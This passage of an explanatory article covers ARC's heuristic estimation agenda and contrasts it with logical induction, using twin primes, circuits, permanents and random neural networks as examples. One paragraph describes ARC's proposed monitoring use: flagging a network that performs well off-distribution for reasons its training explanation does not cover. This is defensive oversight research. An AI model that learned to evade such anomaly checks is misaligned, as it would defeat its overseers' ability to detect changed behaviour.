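Wu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed number of layers, their method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same error once the layers are wide enough. With n values in each layer, it needs about 1/n as much. The proof applies when each layer uses polynomial functions and the target error is fairly small.

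The advantage is clearest for rare events. In another experiment with four hidden layers, the last hidden layer returned 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average was a small probability. With 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. With a similar number of operations, the new method's typical error was under 30 percent even for probabilities 100 times smaller.

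These comparisons count operations rather than running time. In the current program, some steps that need few operations take most of the running time, but the researchers expect better code to fix this.

A larger limitation is that the networks had random weights, which have little hidden structure that could make the default assumptions wrong. According to a comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, ARC's plan has become more concrete since 2025. Estimators now also take a computing budget, and the explanation can be empty for random quantities. A trained network with a trillion parameters would need an explanation roughly as long as the network itself. The experiments therefore support the presumption of independence where it is most likely to hold, but they don't test whether an estimator can use arguments to correct it.

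Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but the method was slightly less efficient than the standard one. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks. ARC has also reported partial progress on networks with one hidden layer where only the output weights are trained.

For trained networks in general, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to watch the training process, record structure as it forms, and give that structure to the estimator as an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the work, says about finding and using such structure that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

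## How does heuristic estimation differ from logical induction?

Both methods estimate quantities that are already fixed, such as the number of twin prime pairs below N. A heuristic estimator should change its estimate as soon as someone supplies a relevant argument. A logical inductor instead adjusts its prices in response to traders' orders, so an argument has a lasting effect only if traders who use it make money.

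### How many twin primes lie below N?

Given the independence argument for twin primes and the known corrections, an estimator should return about 8,250 twin prime pairs for N = 1,000,000 on the first query. It should keep that estimate until it receives an argument that reveals another relation between x and x + 2.

A logical inductor doesn't take arguments as input, and its guarantees mostly concern long series of statements. For example, the statement for day n could be "the number of pairs up to 10ⁿ is within 3 percent of the heuristic estimate". The first few statements are false, because the estimate is about a third too high at 1,000 and 5 percent too high at 10,000. It is 2 percent too high at 100,000, 1 percent too high at a million, and off by less than half a percent at ten million.

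If the statements stay true from then on, a logical inductor's price for them tends to $1, as it does for the bounded consistency claims described earlier. Otherwise, a trader could profit by continuing to buy whenever the price was too low. This strategy doesn't use the independence argument or any number theory.

The argument matters only if the market also prices other counts of prime pairs. For example, pairs that differ by 6 are about twice as common as twin primes, and only one pair differs by 1. A trader that calculates the heuristic estimate for each difference will do better than one that applies the twin prime estimate to all of them. Once such traders have won enough, the market's prices follow the heuristic estimates for new differences too.

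Christiano and colleagues draw the same contrast in their 2022 paper, writing that existing theories of logical uncertainty, including logical induction, "would not automatically recognize intuitively valid heuristic arguments". Such a system wouldn't revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on encountering the heuristic argument for it, though it would eventually learn to rely on arguments of this kind after they had led to accurate predictions. The researchers add that mathematicians also trust these arguments partly because of their track record.

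In a footnote, they apply the point to neural networks. A network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might eventually become a good heuristic estimator. That still wouldn't answer their question, because they want to understand what the network has learned, and its designers would have described only how it learns.

### The differences one by one

| | Logical induction | Heuristic estimation |
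|---|---|---|
| What goes in | time and proved theorems | a quantity and a set of arguments |
| What supports an answer | the record of the traders behind it | structure that the arguments point out |
| When the guarantees should hold | in the limit | at each use |
| Calibration | average error keeps returning close to zero | not required |
| Cost | more than polynomial time | efficient, once someone has found the arguments |
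| Does one exist? | yes, by a proof | nobody knows |

On an early day, a logical inductor may price a statement and its negation at 70 cents each. A heuristic estimator should never give the two probabilities that don't sum to 1 once its arguments include the one-line proof that exactly one of them is true. It may still miss very simple facts. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that an estimator must return 2 for the constant 2 but need not return 4 for the expression 2·2. Someone may have to supply the multiplication as an argument.

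A heuristic estimator that isn't calibrated can repeat the same error. The formula 1.32·N/(ln N)² for the number of twin primes below N is 15 percent too low at a million, 14 percent at ten million and 12 percent at a hundred million. A trader could profit from prices based on it by betting on higher counts, so a logical inductor's prices would eventually correct for the error. An estimator that uses only the arguments behind the formula would keep giving low estimates until someone pointed out that smaller numbers are prime more often.

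Estimators have the advantage when nobody can check the answers. For example, if N is one billion, about one in a billion numbers near e^N is prime. The range from e^N to e^N + 1000N contains a trillion numbers, so a good estimate of how many are prime is 1,000. According to the 2024 paper, the true value is very likely between 500 and 2,000, although proving this may take an infeasible calculation. An estimator could return 1,000 immediately. A logical inductor would eventually do well on a series of such questions, but nobody can say how long that would take.

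The estimator is this fast because it only processes arguments that someone else has already found. Finding a good argument may take centuries, as it did for Fermat's equation.

Speed is also the main reason it is harder to prove that heuristic estimators exist. Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm far too slow to use, but a heuristic estimator has to be efficient. For example, a slow program could ignore its arguments and count the twin primes one by one. For fixed numbers like this count, exact answers have all six properties that Christiano and colleagues ask for, including the presumption of independence, since the exact value of XY is always the exact value of X times that of Y. The program fails to be a heuristic estimator only because it isn't efficient.

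### Why a thousand samples don't explain a circuit

If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. A circuit that outputs 1 on only 99 percent of inputs would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing this. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues concede that such a test is much more convincing than a heuristic argument, because the tester can't have overlooked an important consideration.

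They are still dissatisfied with it, because the samples show that the circuit outputs 1 without showing why. The test would give the same result even if someone had obfuscated the circuit, rewriting it so that it computes the same outputs but nobody can follow how. Under cryptographic assumptions, though, nobody could efficiently find a short proof that the obfuscated circuit always outputs 1 without undoing the obfuscation. Such a proof would distinguish the circuit from a copy altered to give a different output on a single hidden input, and no efficient program can tell the two apart.

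Christiano and colleagues describe sampling as inductive reasoning, which works backwards from observed outputs to the conclusion that something about the circuit must be producing them. Proof is deductive, since it works forwards from the circuit's definition to its outputs. They hope for a deductive estimator that works forwards like a proof, but without requiring certainty.

An example in the 2024 paper shows how much the two kinds of reasoning can differ. The quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

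Calculating a digit changes the estimate only by the difference between that digit and 4.5. If the first ten digits had all been 9, a deductive estimator would give 10 × 9 + 10 × 4.5 = 135. Someone reasoning inductively would suspect that the other ten were also 9 and guess closer to 180.

By this classification, logical induction is inductive because, according to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations*, it puts more weight on algorithms that have done well so far. An individual trader may reason deductively about a circuit, but its influence on the prices depends on its winnings.

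Nobody has formally defined the distinction between deductive estimation and sampling. Banning randomness wouldn't exclude sampling, because an estimator could still test the circuit on a fixed list of inputs that merely looks random, and would learn no more about why the circuit outputs 1. The definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't exclude sampling either. Christiano and colleagues write about deductive estimators that "we can't define this notion formally either".

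Another difficulty is that checking every possible input counts as a deductive proof but explains very little. They suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length. For a circuit with 20 input bits, a proof that checks all 1,048,576 inputs would score far worse than a twenty-step argument that made the result nearly certain. They don't think this exact formula is right, because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others.

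The distinction matters for neural networks because ARC wants to detect when a network performs well on an unusual input for a different reason than in training. The network's record of good performance can't reveal that difference. In ARC's proposal, an estimator would receive arguments that explain the network's low error in training and then estimate its error on the new input. If that estimate is high but the actual error is low, the explanation doesn't cover the new case, and someone should investigate.

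### If the twin primes stopped

Christiano and colleagues imagine that twin primes stop appearing after some point. Near 10¹⁰⁰, a run of 10,000 consecutive primes should include about 57 that begin a twin pair, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻²⁵. If mathematicians found none in that run or the next two, they should stop expecting twin primes, even if nobody could explain the absence. A logical inductor's prices would change in the same way, because traders who bet against further pairs would keep winning.

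A purely deductive estimator would subtract the missing pairs from its count and keep predicting the usual number in the next run. Christiano and colleagues agree that inductive evidence should take precedence in such a case. They want to know whether there must also be a reason for the absence that someone could give the estimator as an argument.

A logical inductor's probability for an undecidable statement can't approach zero, but a heuristic estimator may give probability 0 to a statement that nobody has refuted, such as "there are only finitely many twin primes". As a safeguard, Christiano and colleagues propose a condition called soundness. Whatever arguments have lowered a true statement's probability, some further argument should be able to raise it above a fixed positive level.

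Christiano and colleagues suggest a minimum probability of ε·2^(−length) for a true statement, with length in bits and ε a small constant. For example, there are at most about a million 20-bit statements. If an estimator gave some of them probabilities below one in a million, and those probabilities were calibrated, we should expect fewer than one of them to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar minimum for a logical inductor's limiting prices, which also halves with each extra bit of complexity. For estimators, though, Christiano and colleagues expect soundness to be difficult or impossible to prove, because a proof would have to rule out grand coincidences throughout mathematics.

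### An estimator shouldn't predict its own errors

If you expect your estimate to be too low, you should raise it now. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* calls this the principle of unpredictable errors. With Ẽ(Y, S) again meaning the estimate of Y given a set S of arguments, its simplest form is

Ẽ(Y − Ẽ(Y, S), S) = 0.

The quantity Y − Ẽ(Y, S) is the error, so the estimator's best guess at its own error should be zero. Christiano and colleagues propose two stronger conditions. The first, iterated estimation, applies when S′ is part of a larger set S:

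Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, S), S′) = Ẽ(Y, S′).

In the digit example, let S′ contain only the calculation for √101, and let S contain the calculations for both √101 and √102. Given S′, the estimate of the sum is 90.5, so the estimator's estimate of what it will return given S should also be 90.5. It will return 90, but it cannot predict the direction of the change without using the second calculation.

The second condition, error orthogonality, says that estimates of other quantities shouldn't help to predict the error:

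Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, S))·Ẽ(X, S₁), S₂) = 0,

where S₁ and S₂ are both parts of S. Suppose the estimate of the sum tended to be too low whenever the estimate of one digit was high. Adding a small multiple of the digit's estimate would then improve the estimate of the sum, so the estimator should already have done this.

Iterated estimation resembles a logical inductor's trust in its later prices, which traders enforce by profiting from any lasting gap between current prices and expected later ones. An estimator has no traders, so its designer must secure the property another way. The logical inductor's property is also approximate and holds in the limit, with later prices reflecting whatever the market has learned by then, whereas iterated estimation would hold exactly, from the first use, for any specified set of arguments.

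Christiano and colleagues found two problems with these conditions. First, an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by checking whether the question has the form Ẽ(Y, S) and, if so, returning Ẽ(Y, S′) without reasoning about how the larger set S would affect the estimate. Nobody knows whether this trick is compatible with the other desired properties. Second, the conditions give little help in designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences are about the estimator's own code and don't settle what it should return for an ordinary sum or circuit.

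The researchers therefore tried conditions on the average error over a known distribution of questions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

average of (Y − f(Y))·X = 0.

Suppose Y is 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and f estimates Y as 3b. The error, 2a, averages zero and is independent of f's estimates, but a determines it exactly. So f is accurate with respect to a constant and to itself, but not with respect to a.

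With a few predictors, linear regression gives an estimator that is accurate with respect to all of them, but the regression can be infeasible to compute. For estimating the average product of several related normal variables, Christiano and colleagues prove that finding an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a large logical puzzle. They conjecture that no other kind of accurate estimator is feasible either. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but Christiano and colleagues leave the general case open.

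Regression can also give absurd answers, as they found with the permanent of a matrix. For a two-by-two grid of numbers, the permanent is the product of the two entries on one diagonal plus the product of the two on the other. A grid with 30 in one corner and 1 in the other three has a permanent of 30 + 1 = 31. Three rough estimates are available:

- Pick one entry at random from each row, take the average product and double it, which gives 31.
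- Do the same with columns, which also gives 31.
- Pick any two entries independently, take the average product and double it, which gives about 136.

If the grid entries are independent standard normal draws, the regression multiplies the first two estimates by 0.8 and the third by −0.4. For this grid it returns 24.8 + 24.8 − 54.5, or about −5. A grid of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent, and the row and column estimates were both exactly right here. Multiplying those two estimates and dividing by the third always gives a positive answer for positive grids (7 here), but it isn't accurate in the required sense. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed, and they leave open how to formalize the principle.

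### A trader can run an estimator

If someone found a good heuristic estimator, a logical inductor could use it. Suppose the statement for day n is that some input to a particular n-bit scrambling program produces all zeros, and the heuristic estimate is about 63 percent each time, as for SHA-256. If the market prices these statements at 50 cents and the estimate is right on average, a trader that runs the estimator and buys shares gains about 13 cents a share. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't stay at 50 cents.

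TradingFirm's list already includes a trader for every pairing of an efficient estimator with an efficient method of choosing arguments. The market can also use an argument A about φ that comes from outside. The statement "the estimator returns 0.63 for φ when given A" describes a finished computation, so the deductive process can publish it as a theorem. The price of φ given this theorem should come to reflect how often statements with such estimates have been true.

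In this sense, logical induction can include heuristic estimation. But this is of limited use, because the theory assumes only that all the traders are on the list and doesn't identify which of them run good estimators. To extract a good estimator, someone would have to wait an unknown number of days, find a winning trader among an enormous number of others, and work out what it was doing. That trader might be as hard to understand as a trained neural network. The market price doesn't provide an explanation either, because it combines the orders of many traders.

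The market also needs results to learn from. The twin prime conjecture is a single statement, and if it is undecidable, no bet on it will ever pay out. As with Zhang's theorem, the criterion doesn't determine how much successful estimates for other questions should change the conjecture's price.

Incorporating logical induction into heuristic estimation is no easier. The definition of an estimator allows inductive arguments, so an estimator could take a market price as an argument and adopt it as its estimate. But Christiano and colleagues note that it is hard to accept inductive evidence while keeping the six properties, and such an estimator's answers would no longer come with explanations. They expect realistic reasoning to combine deduction and induction, using deduction to form a starting estimate and observations to adjust it. On this view, theories like logical induction help set the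 standard for judging a proposed estimator.

### Doubts that a general estimator exists

A sceptic can accept every example in the 2022 paper and still doubt that a common theory underlies them. Some questions in number theory happen to suit both proof and statistics, but neither this nor the frequent success of the bell curve means that a single formal language of argument includes both.

The best reply comes from circuits with surprising behaviour. Suppose a circuit with many inputs and five output bits never outputs 00000. Its last step might set the final bit to 1, which gives a short proof. Or the final bit might depend on only three of the inputs. These have eight combinations, so a random rule would give 1 for all of them with probability 1/256, which is small but far larger than the chance for a random function of all the inputs. A full account of why circuits have this property must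 include both kinds of reason, and mixtures of them. This makes it reasonable to look for a common theory, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

A stronger objection is that the presumption of independence gives different answers depending on which facts we start from. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so independence suggests that 1/24 are divisible by both. But if we first note that multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even, and treat the two conditions as independent among even numbers, we get 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is correct. An estimator needs a rule for which facts we may start from, or people could use it to support almost anything.

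Christiano and colleagues describe a version of this problem. Mathematicians often treat the primes as a random set with the right density. But if an argument could prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, they say, it could trivially produce arbitrary conclusions. They therefore aim first for estimators in narrow areas, such as circuits, where arguments involve no claims about infinitely many cases. They also think it very unlikely that all reasoning about uncertain quantities has a simple formalization, and hope only that the deductive part does. This narrower aim is sensible, but they haven't found a satisfactory estimator for circuits either.

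Cryptography gives another reason for doubt. A designer can build a circuit with a surprising property that nobody can explain without a secret key. The idea of an estimator could still be sound, because an estimator only has to recognize the explanation when someone supplies it, just as a proof checker doesn't have to find proofs. But even a good estimator could be useless when nobody can supply the explanation.

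Christiano and colleagues' main evidence on the other side is historical. They believe that mathematicians have found adequate heuristic explanations for a significant majority of the well-studied numerical patterns, including many that nobody has proved. They would expect a thorough investigation of an unexplained pattern to find an explanation within months or perhaps years. This is an informal judgement, and nobody can check it properly without a formal definition of an explanation. The best candidate they know for an exception is the consistency of strong axiom systems, and they can't yet tell whether any heuristic argument for it exists.
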